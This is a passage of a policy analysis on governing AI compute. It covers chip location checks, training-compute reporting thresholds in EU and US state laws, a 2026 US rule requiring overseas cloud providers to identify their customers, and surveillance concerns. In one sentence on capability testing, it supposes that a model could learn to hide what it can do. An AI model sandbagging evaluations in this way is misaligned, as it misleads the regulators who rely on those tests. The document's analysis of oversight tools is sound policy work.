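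This is why Avellar and Grunewald want to layer the methods, with continuous delay checks, periodic video inspections, and visits for high-risk exports and unexplained failures. The pattern of failures would also help show which ones to investigate. Ten scattered chips that stop responding are probably faulty, but a whole shipment that stops responding on the same day warrants a phone call and perhaps a visit.

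### How long untracked chips would matter

If every new chip from some date onwards can answer a location check, the older ones become a smaller and smaller part of the total. How fast this happens depends mainly on how quickly the world's stock of AI compute grows. Suppose that the stock doubles every T years and that owners keep their old chips. After t years, the share of compute that can take part is:

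share = 1 − 2^(−t/T)

Estimates of growth vary, so the table shows three assumed rates.

| Installed compute doubles every | 50% equipped after | 90% equipped after | 99% equipped after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6 months | 1.7 years | 3.3 years |
| 1 year | 1 year | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
| 2 years | 2 years | 6.6 years | 13.3 years |

The six-month row matches the growth in compute for notable training runs, but the total stock of compute may not grow at the same rate. The one-year row fits reasonably well with an estimate Ansari cites for more ambitious hardware, such as meters that count a chip's operations. Under that estimate, chipmakers would need 18 months to four years to develop the hardware and another four years to deploy it widely. With a one-year doubling time, new chips would make up about 94% of compute after four years.

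If the world's stock of chips doubles yearly, newly equipped chips would therefore make up most of it after about a year. But if no older chips were scrapped, there would still be as much older compute when the share reached 90% as the whole world had at the start. If owners retired a fifth of their old chips each year, the share would reach 90% after about 2.5 years instead of 3.3 at the same growth rate, although some owners would sell their old chips to buyers who are harder to trace.

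If compute doubles every year, each year of delay doubles the stock of older chips that can't take part. A government that waited for good evidence that alignment was hard would then need more than three years to cover 90% of compute, plus development time. This is one of the stronger arguments for acting early, but it applies mainly to methods that need new hardware. A software update could cover Blackwell chips already in use, and registries and inspections can cover chips of any age.

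The calculation also assumes that every manufacturer takes part. If a fifth of new compute came from companies that didn't take part, the equipped share could never exceed 80%. Chips that Google and Amazon keep in their own data centres might be a small problem, because auditors could visit a few known companies, but Chinese chips would be a large one.

### Does a location check make chips less secure?

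The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which opposes the Chip Security Act, argues that a location requirement would create a new way to attack the chips it is meant to protect. American and allied governments use the same products, so a hacker who found a flaw in the checking system might learn where their chips are. The group is more worried that the system could become a way to disable chips, because the Senate version of the bill asks officials to study ways of changing how illegally acquired chips work.

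It cites the Clipper chip as a warning. The US National Security Agency designed this encryption chip in 1993 with a back door for law enforcement, and a researcher at AT&T found a serious flaw in the back door the next year. Only one commercial phone ever used the chip.

Supporters reply that a location check does much less than Clipper did. *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act*, an advocacy page from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, says that the method uses security features already in the chips, that companies rather than the government would prove where the chips are, and that isolated data centres could have periodic audits instead. Transformer adds that the check doesn't reveal a chip's exact position or expose the data it is processing.

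The Clipper comparison seems weak as an objection to the check itself. Clipper had to give the government a way into private messages, while a chip that signs a random number gives nobody access to its work. The comparison is much stronger against remote shutdown, where a stolen credential could turn off a hospital's computers or an army's. Even a simple check has risks, because new firmware can contain bugs and a central list of where advanced chips are would be valuable to thieves. Nvidia has reduced the first risk by publishing its monitoring program's code and designing the program so that it can't change a customer's settings.

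A location check that owners will accept may be too easy for smugglers to avoid. Customers can inspect Nvidia's location-check program and choose whether to install it, which is a good reason to trust it, but a smuggler can remove it. A check built into the chip so that the owner can't remove it would be harder to evade, but owners would then have to trust the manufacturer and the government behind it, and some won't. Chinese regulators have already questioned Nvidia about back doors, and buyers elsewhere may prefer a supplier whose chips don't require that trust.

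One way around this is to leave the program removable but require an owner whose chips stop responding to accept an inspection or lose access to new ones. The chip would need to do less, but inspectors would need to do more, and BIS has a small budget and outdated technology. The threat of losing access would also do little to deter an owner who doesn't need more chips. And no location check shows who is using a chip. As the Center for Cybersecurity Policy points out, a server in Singapore could be doing ordinary work for an American cloud company or training a model for a Chinese shell company.

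## Setting a reporting threshold for large training runs

Even with a perfect chip registry, officials wouldn't know which data centres were training an advanced model. The simplest way to find out is to make developers report it, and a reporting threshold determines which developers have to. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts wrote at the governor's request, calls such a threshold a simple decision rule and gives 10²⁶ FLOP as an example.

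The reporting threshold is an easy first filter that saves regulators from examining thousands of models and spares most developers any paperwork. It does not measure danger, since a model above the threshold may be harmless and a smaller one may help somebody make a weapon. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that the burden is light because only a few companies can carry out the largest training runs, and they do so only once or twice a year.

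### How big a run of 10²⁶ operations is

Nvidia's H100 chip can do 989 trillion operations per second (989 teraFLOP per second) on the 16-bit numbers common in AI training. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other, so a developer might get 40% of that speed in practice. There are 7,776,000 seconds in 90 days, so in that time one chip would do:

989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.08 × 10²¹ operations

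Dividing 10²⁶ by this figure gives about 32,500 chips. That is only about 0.2% of the more than 15 million H100 equivalents in the world in January 2026, but it is still a large and conspicuous installation. The number of chips needed depends on the assumed efficiency, and at 30% utilisation it rises to about 43,000.

The same arithmetic gives a sense of other proposed thresholds. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for verifying or enforcing an international AI agreement, and four of them include specific numbers. The costs below assume a rental price of $2 per chip per hour.

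| Training compute (FLOP) | H100s needed for 90 days | Rental cost | Where the number appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 3 | $14,000 | Start of regulation in one proposal |
| 10²⁴ | 325 | $1.4 million | Ban in the same proposal |
| 10²⁵ | 3,250 | $14 million | EU AI Act; ban in a second proposal |
| 10²⁶ | 32,500 | $140 million | California, New York and Illinois laws |
| 10²⁷ | 325,000 | $1.4 billion | Ban in two other proposals |

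A low threshold covers more models, but the smaller training runs it adds are harder to govern through compute. The 325 chips in the second row would fit in about forty servers, which an ordinary company could keep in its server room.

### The thresholds now in law

The European Union's AI Act has the lowest threshold now in force, 10²⁵ FLOP. It presumes that a general-purpose model above this threshold poses "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It must then test the model, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can apply the same rules to a model below the threshold if it considers that model equally risky.

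California, New York and Illinois have all set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations and define a frontier model in almost identical words. California's SB 53, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), came first. It was followed by the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and then the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

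| Law | Threshold (FLOP) | Status in December 2026 | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Duties on these models since August 2025 | Notification, testing, risk reduction, incident reports |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | In force since January 2026 | Public report on each new model; incident reports within 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | As in California, but incident reports within 72 hours; registration of large developers |
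| Illinois SB 315 | 10²⁶ | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, some duties a year later | As in New York, plus a yearly outside audit from 2028 |

New York opened its registration portal on 10 November, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). A week later, the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law. Illinois's governor signed its AI safety law on 6 July, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

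All three states divide developers into two tiers. Anyone who trains a model above the threshold is a "frontier developer" and must publish basic information about each new model when releasing it and report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year is a "large frontier developer". It must also publish a safety framework and send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any catastrophic risks it has found in its internal use of its models.

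These laws reach well beyond the three states because they cover models used there. Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) calls them a de facto national standard for reporting safety incidents.

But none of the three state laws requires a developer to announce a training run. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training, but its main duties begin when it releases the model, uses it internally or has an incident. New York and Illinois require large developers to file a disclosure statement, but it only has to list names, addresses, major owners and contact details. A regulator who wanted to delay a dangerous run might first hear of it when the model was finished. A US federal rule required reports of training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, but it lapsed in January 2025. Of the laws in the table, only the EU's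 gives a government notice early enough to act during training. New York's regulator could move toward earlier notice without a new statute, since the RAISE Act lets it consider additional reporting requirements.

Developers also decide for themselves whether they are above the threshold. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) advises them to record their computing assumptions in a memorandum. Ansari points out that neither the EU Act nor the old federal rule included an independent technical way to check reported compute or find undisclosed runs. Illinois' audits won't solve this problem, because a company that claims to be below the threshold doesn't have to hire an auditor.

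The penalties are small too. In New York and Illinois, the maximum fine for failing to report an incident is $1 million for a first violation, which is less than 1% of the rental cost of a run at the threshold, and $3 million for each later one. Only large frontier developers face these fines, though smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report incidents.

### The debate in 2024

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made the best-known case for thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They argued that training compute was the most suitable measure for deciding which general-purpose models deserved scrutiny, because it correlates with capability, developers can measure it early, and outsiders can verify it. In their view, crossing a threshold should lead to notification and testing, and the test results, rather than compute alone, should determine which precautions a developer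 must take.

Sara Hooker, who then ran the research lab of the AI company Cohere, concluded in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that thresholds, as governments were using them, were short-sighted and likely to fail. Smaller models kept outperforming larger, older ones, and nobody could predict well which abilities would appear at which scale. If governments used thresholds at all, she thought, they should update the numbers as the field changed and combine them with other measures of risk.

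A compute threshold is easier to defend against the objection that it covers too many models than against the objection that it misses some. If it covers a harmless model, the developer has to do some paperwork, but a dangerous model below the threshold may get no scrutiny.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Developments since then have mostly strengthened Hooker's side. In 2024 the largest part of the compute behind a leading model usually went into pre-training, in which the model learns from a huge body of text. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning and inference have since become relatively more important. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for good answers after pre-training. Inference is the computing a model does while it works on a user's request, and a developer can increase it to get better results.

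The state laws deal with the first change by adding reinforcement learning and fine-tuning to the total, but they don't deal with the second. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing regimes and finds that all of them set duties by training compute and none attaches any duty to inference. If two companies trained identical models and one ran its model a thousand times longer on each problem, that company would have no extra obligations.

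Even a leading model can fall below the state threshold. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. If that is right, the state laws would not have required a report on GPT-5 even if they had been in force at the time.

Developers also train smaller models on the outputs of larger ones, a technique called distillation. The small model gets some of the benefit of the large model's training, but the state laws count only the computing that went into the small one. The first version of New York's law covered any model distilled from a frontier model if the computing for it cost more than $5 million, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. New York then adopted California's definition of which models the law covers, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations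 (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports, and the final text has no distillation clause. The EU Act does a little better, because its preamble counts the computing used to generate synthetic training data.

### How fast a fixed number goes out of date

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, a developer needs only 1/gᵗ as much after t years. A state that kept its reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations for three years would then exempt runs far more capable than those it exempted at the start. If g = 3, a run just below the threshold would be as effective as one of 2.7 × 10²⁷ operations would have been three years earlier. If g = 6, the equivalent would be 2.2 × 10²⁸ operations.

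The slower rate is close to the standard estimate. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed for language models to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, or 2.8 times a year. Their confidence interval is five to 14 months, which is 1.8 to 5.3 times a year, so the erosion over three years could be anywhere from sixfold to about 150-fold. Six times a year is slightly above the annual range, but the data end before the recent growth of reinforcement learning, so they can't rule out that rate for current systems.

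A rough check gives a similar answer. Epoch estimates that GPT-4, released in March 2023, took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. DeepSeek reported using 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for its V3 model, which came out 21 months later and was clearly better than the original GPT-4. That is a 6.4-fold reduction in training compute, or about 2.9-fold a year. OpenAI has alleged that DeepSeek trained on outputs from OpenAI's models. If so, distillation accounts for part of the reduction.

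The largest runs keep growing. If their compute doubles every six months, as it did on average after 2010, today's largest run will be 1/64 the size of the largest in three years. A fixed threshold will therefore cover more and more models that are no longer near the frontier. Only a handful of models now exceed 10²⁶ FLOP, but unnamed analysts project about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

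A fixed threshold therefore becomes too low for finding new abilities and too high for preventing misuse. If alignment is hard, the main worry is a system with abilities nobody has seen before. The largest runs are still a reasonable place to look for one, so the threshold could rise with the frontier. If alignment is easy, the main worry is misuse, and a model that can help build a weapon doesn't become safer because newer models can do more. The threshold would then have to fall by about two-thirds every year. One threshold can't do both, which is a problem for the claim that the same tool is useful in both cases.

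Even a reporting threshold that fell fast enough would only partly protect against misuse. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that existing thresholds set duties for developers but barely address who may obtain the resulting capability.

### Ways to repair the threshold

A legislature could lower the threshold itself, but to keep up with threefold yearly gains in efficiency, it would have to make a tenfold cut about every two years. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends giving regulators the power to revise thresholds quickly, and the EU lets the Commission do so through a delegated act, without a new law. The American states are slower. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, but its recommendations go to the legislature. New York's regulator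 will make its first recommendations in 2028 and the Illinois agency by 2029.

Repeated cuts work only for a while. After six years at this rate, a threshold that started at 10²⁶ would be about 1.4 × 10²³, equivalent to 45 H100s running for 90 days. It would then cover university departments and fairly small companies, and would no longer be easy to administer. Site size is also becoming a weaker sign of a large run. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, finds that developers may be able to spread large runs across many smaller sites, and recommends countermeasures including chip tracking and whistleblowing.

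Regulators could use capability tests instead, which come much closer to measuring what they care about. SB 53 lists practical standards for any new definition: developers should be able to tell before training whether the law covers them, coverage should be simple to determine, and outsiders should be able to verify the result. Capability tests do badly on the first standard, because nobody knows exactly what a model can do before it is trained. A low score may also reflect careless testing, or a model that has learned to hide what it can do.

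Tests are more useful as a second stage. Developers whose training runs exceed the compute threshold would have to run them, and the results would determine what else those developers must do. Heim and Koessler suggested something similar. The threshold would still miss capable models trained with less compute, so regulators would need a power like the European Commission's to make individual models subject to the rules.

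The other option is to regulate companies by size or spending. Outsiders can check revenue in audited accounts, and it doesn't lose its meaning when algorithms improve. But revenue is a poor guide to a company's models, because a start-up can raise billions of dollars and train a very powerful system before it sells anything. Spending on AI development would be a better guide. New York's original law came close to using it, applying to developers that had spent over $100 million on compute for training frontier models. But a fixed dollar threshold allows more compute as chips get cheaper. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours, so it costs more than $100 million only if each hour costs more than about $1.42.

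The revenue tests in present state laws can't correct the weaknesses of the compute threshold, because a company has the heavier duties only if it exceeds both limits. Adding a revenue test can therefore only reduce the number of companies covered. A legislature could instead apply those duties to any company that either trains a large model or spends a large amount on AI development each year. This would cover a rich company whose models are small and efficient, or one that gets most of its capability from inference. It would also give the regulator a stable set of companies to deal with, which matters if officials may one day have to ask them to slow down.

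A reporting threshold would do little about a small group that modifies a powerful model somebody else has released. Such a group spends very little, and the state laws don't count it as a frontier developer because it hasn't used the required computing power itself.

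## Making cloud providers know their customers

Developers decide for themselves whether they have crossed a reporting threshold, and a government that doubts them has few ways to check. But if a developer rents chips from a cloud provider, the provider already knows how many it rented out and for how long. A know-your-customer rule would also require the provider to find out who the customer is and who owns or controls it.

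### Why renting escapes rules on selling

Export controls have traditionally applied to goods. For several years the US has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China and to companies elsewhere with a Chinese parent. But Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in a Malaysian data centre and use them over the internet. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), a law firm guide to the new US rule, confirms that restricted companies rented capacity abroad, including in Southeast Asia. BIS had advised that selling computing capacity fell outside its rules, because the provider doesn't send the user any goods, software or technology.

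Rented compute is also easier to regulate than sold chips, because a cloud provider can limit how much a customer uses or cut the customer off at any time, while a seller has little control over a chip once it is sold. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim made this argument in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), and most later proposals derive from that paper. They wanted the US government to require providers to check customers who rent more than a threshold amount of compute, keep records on them, and report those who are high-risk. The threshold would change over time so that the scheme covered only frontier developers.

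*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Heim, Egan and colleagues, proposed a larger role for cloud providers. Besides keeping records, they would secure the models on their machines, verify what customers said about their work, and enforce the rules. A government would need that enforcement to slow AI development.

### What a provider can see

A provider can learn a good deal without opening a customer's files. It knows the name on the contract and where the money comes from. It also knows how many chips it assigned to the customer and for how long, so it can calculate the most computing the customer could have done on them. For example, 500 H100s working without pause for 90 days could do about 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations on 16-bit numbers, so a customer can't have reached the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ on those chips alone.

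The provider can also measure the traffic between machines, even when the customer has encrypted the contents. Chips training one large model have to exchange results after every step, which usually produces heavy traffic at regular intervals. Chips answering users' questions can work in small separate groups and are busier when users are awake. *Governing Through the Cloud* concludes that such information, most of which providers already have, can show both the type of work and the amount of computing.

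Training is probably harder to distinguish from serving users now than it was in 2024, because in reinforcement learning a model spends much of its time generating answers. These measurements also don't show what a model is for. A provider might be able to tell that a customer is training a very large model, but it would have to ask whether the model will write poems or design viruses, and the customer could lie.

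### The American rule of November 2026

The US now requires data centres abroad to identify their customers, although the rule is an export control written with China in mind. It took effect on 19 November 2026 as an interim final rule, which binds companies while BIS is still collecting comments. The rule's text uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so it covers far more than the superintelligence that worries MIRI.

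The rule concerns companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 such countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Anyone who exports advanced chips, or servers containing them, needs a licence if they know the hardware is going to a data centre that gives these "restricted" companies access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. The same applies to re-exports and to transfers within a foreign country.

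Total processing performance, or TPP, is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works on. An H100's TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. Aggregate TPP is the sum of all the chips' TPP, so about 760 H100s would reach the limit. About 190 chips with four times the TPP would also reach it.

A few invented customers of a German data centre show where the line falls:

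| Customer | H100s rented | Aggregate TPP | Licence needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris start-up training its own model | 20,000 | 316 million | No |
| Irish subsidiary of a Shenzhen company | 700 | 11 million | No |
| The same subsidiary | 1,000 | 15.8 million | Yes |
| Singapore laboratory training a model for a Beijing company | 1,000 | 15.8 million | Yes |
| Irish subsidiary of a Shenzhen company, recommending products to shoppers | 1,000 | 15.8 million | Probably not, if the supplier reports it |

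The fourth row follows from the words "to or for". Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the rule covers a customer from an unrestricted country who trains models for a restricted company, helps train them, or provides them to the company. The German operator therefore has to know something about its customers' customers.

An operator can't avoid the limit by dividing a customer's chips among several of its buildings. The rule adds up capacity across "linked data centres", meaning sites whose networks let them share work and resources as one system. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) says the rule doesn't settle whether an operator also has to add up the chips rented by unrelated customers. For example, eight unrelated Chinese start-ups that each rent 100 H100s from the same operator would together exceed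 the limit, though none comes close to it alone.

The operator may need a licence too, even if it had no part in importing the chips. If it bought them for German customers and later rents 1,000 to the Irish subsidiary, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer within the country, although the chips stay in the same racks. Suppliers who ship without a licence must warn buyers about this.

The rule's most useful provision for AI oversight covers data centre operators who won't answer questions about their customers. A supplier has to find out how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including whether restricted parties own or control them, directly or indirectly. If the data centre refuses or can't provide enough information, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. An operator that doesn't answer can therefore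 lose its supply of new chips. A location check that a chip fails by not responding works on the same principle. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) points out that even without the presumption, "knowledge" in export law includes awareness that something is highly probable.

Data centres that already served restricted companies on this scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, not just apply for one. The provision applies to those supplying a "significant" volume of computing power. It doesn't define "significant", but BIS seems to mean the same 12 million. BIS will judge applications case by case, so the rule is not a complete ban.

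The rule makes an exception for "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content, as on shopping sites and social networks. The customer must use the chips for nothing else, and any system that generates new text, images or software doesn't qualify. The supplier has to report the arrangement to BIS. But Katten found that the rule's introduction contradicts the exception by saying that operators of such systems need a licence after 90 days. A provider who can see only chip counts and traffic may also have to rely on the customer's account of what the chips are doing.

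A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer plans to do with them, because BIS thinks chips sent there are especially likely to end up with prohibited users. Holland & Knight also lists a requirement for the United Arab Emirates. Buyers with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent don't need a licence for the five countries, but the supplier must report its shipments monthly. According to National Law Review (2026), the reports must name the parties, their ultimate parents and any further end users, and give the product, quantity and TPP. This information is much of what a chip registry would need for its first entry, though the list doesn't include serial numbers.

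### How small the limit is

The previous section's estimate was that a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 32,500 H100s for 90 days. The new limit is about one forty-third of that. With the same assumption that chips reach 40% of their top speed, a customer who stayed just under the limit would need the following times:

| Training run | Operations | Time on 758 H100s |
|---|---|---|
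| DeepSeek V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 4 months |
| EU threshold | 10²⁵ | 13 months |
| GPT-4 (Epoch AI's estimate) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.2 years |
| US state thresholds | 10²⁶ | 10.6 years |

The capacity that the rule leaves free is too small to train a 2026 frontier model in a useful time, but large enough to train a model like DeepSeek V3, which was impressive at the end of 2024. The rule limits how much hardware a customer can use at once but not for how long, so a customer could keep its 758 chips running for years without a licence.

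The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the new rule rescinds, was more generous to small buyers. It would have let a single buyer receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rulemaking* (2025). That is about 1,700 H100s. The new rule's number isn't strictly comparable, since it counts chips in use by restricted customers rather than chips shipped in a year.

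A low limit makes sense if the aim is to deny computing power to a rival. It also has a safety argument, because each year developers can do more with the same number of chips. But while operators can easily get to know a few very large customers well, 760 chips is an ordinary order for a medium-sized cloud company, so they will have to check many customers who pose no particular danger.

### Whether BIS has the power to do this

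WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) contrasts the rule with BIS's earlier advice that computing capacity was a service outside export controls. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export law to remote access through cloud services, apparently because it thought it needed Congress to act first. The House of Representatives passed the bill by an overwhelming majority in mid-January 2026, according to Li's *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*, but it had not become law when the rule came out. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

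The rule partly avoids the problem by regulating hardware and its use after export, rather than the rental itself. This argument looks strongest for a chip that hasn't shipped yet, since refusing an export because of how the buyer will use it is a normal part of export control. It looks weaker for a chip that has been in a Thai data centre for two years, when the only change is that the operator has signed a new customer. WilmerHale adds that the 90-day provision doesn't identify which prohibition a licence would lift. The stated penalty for not getting one is that operators may "face future export restrictions".

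BIS also says that part of this was already illegal, because an older rule covered chips exported on behalf of a restricted company, including cases where that company was the main remote user of a data centre, with over half its computing. It wants companies that broke that rule to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about earlier deals significant but contestable. The claims may also discourage operators from being candid, because describing their old customers accurately could mean admitting a violation.

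BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS" (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). WilmerHale takes the wording as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule. BIS still has to process the licences and investigate violations, and it may do so less vigorously if it didn't want the job.

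A court could plausibly strike down the duties on existing chips and leave the controls on new exports in place. The effect would be limited if computing capacity keeps growing quickly, because chips made after the rule took effect would soon outnumber the older ones.

### How customer checks fail

Resellers are the most ordinary problem. A provider may rent 5,000 chips to a company that rents them on to fifty others, and know only the first company. Its contract may not give it the right to ask about the rest, which is why the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects many contracts to need amending. A reseller with legitimate customers can usually say something about them, so a refusal is a warning sign.

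A customer can also spread its work over several accounts, each below the limit. If the accounts are all with one provider, it has a fair chance of noticing, because they may share a source of payment, start and stop on the same day, or exchange heavy traffic although they supposedly belong to strangers. If the accounts are with different providers, each provider sees one small customer and nothing suspicious. Somebody would have to compare the providers' records, which the rule doesn't collect centrally. It requires suppliers to gather information and be able to produce it, which helps an investigation only after somebody has a reason to start one.

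Shell companies can defeat identity checks. The provider looks up the owner and finds a real company with genuine papers and a director who has no obvious link to whoever is behind it. A new company with few employees and a very large budget should attract attention, but many honest AI start-ups look the same. Banks have checked their customers for decades and still open accounts for front companies.

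Other providers don't want to know who their customers are. Some use chips that US law doesn't cover, so the rule doesn't bind them. Others already have all the American chips they need and have little to lose. BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) lists the possible consequences, which include import restrictions, new licence requirements and sanctions on the people involved. Those threats are credible against a country that sells a lot to the United States. But BIS must first detect the evasion, and it may have no better evidence than data centres that are much larger than local demand would explain.

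Most of these failures leave the paperwork in order, which makes the rule hard to evaluate. If few operators apply for licences in the coming year, restricted companies may have stopped renting, or they may be renting under other names. Inspectors could learn more by thoroughly investigating large customers chosen at random, just as random requests for chips would test a registry.

### What safety gets from it

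The rule depends on where a customer's owners are based. Under this rule, the Paris start-up in the table could use its 20,000 chips to train a dangerous model without anybody needing a licence or telling a government. A Chinese hospital group that rented 1,000 chips to study X-rays would need a licence. The operator has to consider what a customer is training only when deciding whether the work is for a restricted company or qualifies as a recommender system.

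If alignment is hard, a government that wanted to slow AI development would need a list of everyone using very large amounts of compute, including American companies, and the power to limit them. The rule provides neither. It applies to chips outside the United States, so it doesn't appear to require providers on American soil to identify their customers. A BIS proposal of January 2024 would have required them to identify foreign ones. If alignment is easy, the rule may keep some computing power from hostile states, but a small group adapting a released model needs far fewer than 760 chips.

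Complying with it could still produce something useful, because operators will have to measure how much computing each group of related customers uses across linked sites and find out who owns those customers. Katten advises operators to write contracts that ban restricted uses and let them audit, suspend or terminate a customer. These tasks are close to the record-keeping and enforcement roles that *Governing Through the Cloud* described, and the technical work would be much the same if the rule were triggered by the size of a rental instead of the customer's nationality. The operators' legal rights would need rewriting, since a contract that lets them cut off a Chinese front company doesn't let them cut off a Californian developer.

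A version written for safety could apply to every customer, wherever it is headquartered, and start at a higher limit, such as about 51 million TPP. That is 3,250 H100s, enough to reach the EU's threshold in 90 days. Far fewer customers rent that many chips than rent 760, so providers could check each one more thoroughly for the same money. This version would need a clear statute, because a duty to identify domestic customers has even less to do with export control than the present rule does.

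Even that version would miss developers who own their data centres. Google trains its models on its own machines, so no separate provider can check what it says it is doing. Customer checks are therefore more useful for companies that rent, including several of the leading AI laboratories. For those that don't, governments would have to rely on self-reporting or inspections.

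## Designing the tools to reveal as little as possible

Inspectors inside a developer's data centre could check what the company says about its training runs, but they might also see its trade secrets, its customers' data and the work of people who have nothing to do with dangerous AI. This is why critics often say that governing compute means surveillance. How much an inspector learns depends heavily on the design of the tool, and engineers have proposed several ways to check a rule while showing the inspector little else.

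### The surveillance objection

An expert on AI workloads who played a leading role in advising the US government on chip export controls has raised a serious objection to the comparison advocates often make between AI chips and uranium. Uranium has two main uses, bombs and electricity, and inspectors can make sure a country uses it only for electricity by watching the fuel, without watching the households that use the power. But AI chips have so many legitimate uses that officials who wanted to stop only the dangerous ones would have to look into everybody's computing. The adviser spent months looking for a technical method that would identify the excessively risky uses and leave nearly all the others private, and concluded that it probably doesn't exist. The adviser accepts some export controls and know-your-customer rules, but thinks that harsher controls bring greater risks of their own.

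Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, answered the broader charge in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, published in Astral Codex Ten in July 2026. He was defending Plan A, a proposal for the US and China to regulate AI together. The plan would require chip factories, companies that buy AI chips and the data centres that host them to register with the government and accept inspections. Alexander compares this with US rules on medicines such as Xanax, whose manufacturers and pharmacies must also register and keep their stock secure. A month's supply still costs $14, and most people outside the business don't notice the rules. He guesses that the chip rules would raise prices by a few per cent, while the price of a given amount of computing falls by about 30% a year. He adds that US rules from January 2026 already make chipmakers show that their customers check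 their own customers, and that, as far as he knew, Plan A's critics had not commented on those rules.

The Xanax comparison works well for factories but less well for end users, because pharmacies record each patient's prescriptions in a database that every doctor in the state can search. The equivalent for AI would be a list of who rented computing power. Plan A would also go beyond record-keeping by eventually letting either government halt the chips remotely.

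The adviser and Alexander could both be right, because they mostly have different rules in mind. An inspector can enforce a limit on the size of training runs without knowing what any model is for. The adviser's conclusion applies to rules that require someone to judge how a model is used, such as a ban on dangerous uses.

Readers of Astral Codex Ten were more worried about home computers. One had built a desktop in 2016 from cheap old server parts, and feared that data-centre chips would need a permit just as they became affordable second-hand. That reader would accept rules only for hardware too powerful to run from a normal household socket, and only if the limit rose as technology improved. Others doubted that anyone could define an AI chip, since graphics and AI use much the same arithmetic. They expected chipmakers to design products just below any limit and regulators to keep widening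 the rules.

Other readers replied that AI chips differ measurably from consumer ones, and that regulators draw arbitrary lines all the time. American food inspectors, for example, allow an average of three rodent hairs in 100 grams of apple butter but not four. Alexander cites Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model would take 5–10% of all the world's phones and computers, linked together. Plan A would consider limits on consumer hardware only if the total were heading for about twice its present level, which it would reach in the mid-2030s at current growth.

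Home users therefore have little to fear soon, but the longer-run effect on them depends on the rule's purpose. The same capability takes less compute every year, so a rule meant to keep today's dangerous abilities out of everyone's reach would eventually have to cover home machines, while a rule that applied only to the largest training runs of the day would not.

### What each design reveals

Privacy also affects whether the tools work. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) repeats a warning from Sastry and colleagues that people are likely to evade compute controls, especially ones that severely affect their privacy or access to chips. A tool that reveals less should give people less reason to evade it.

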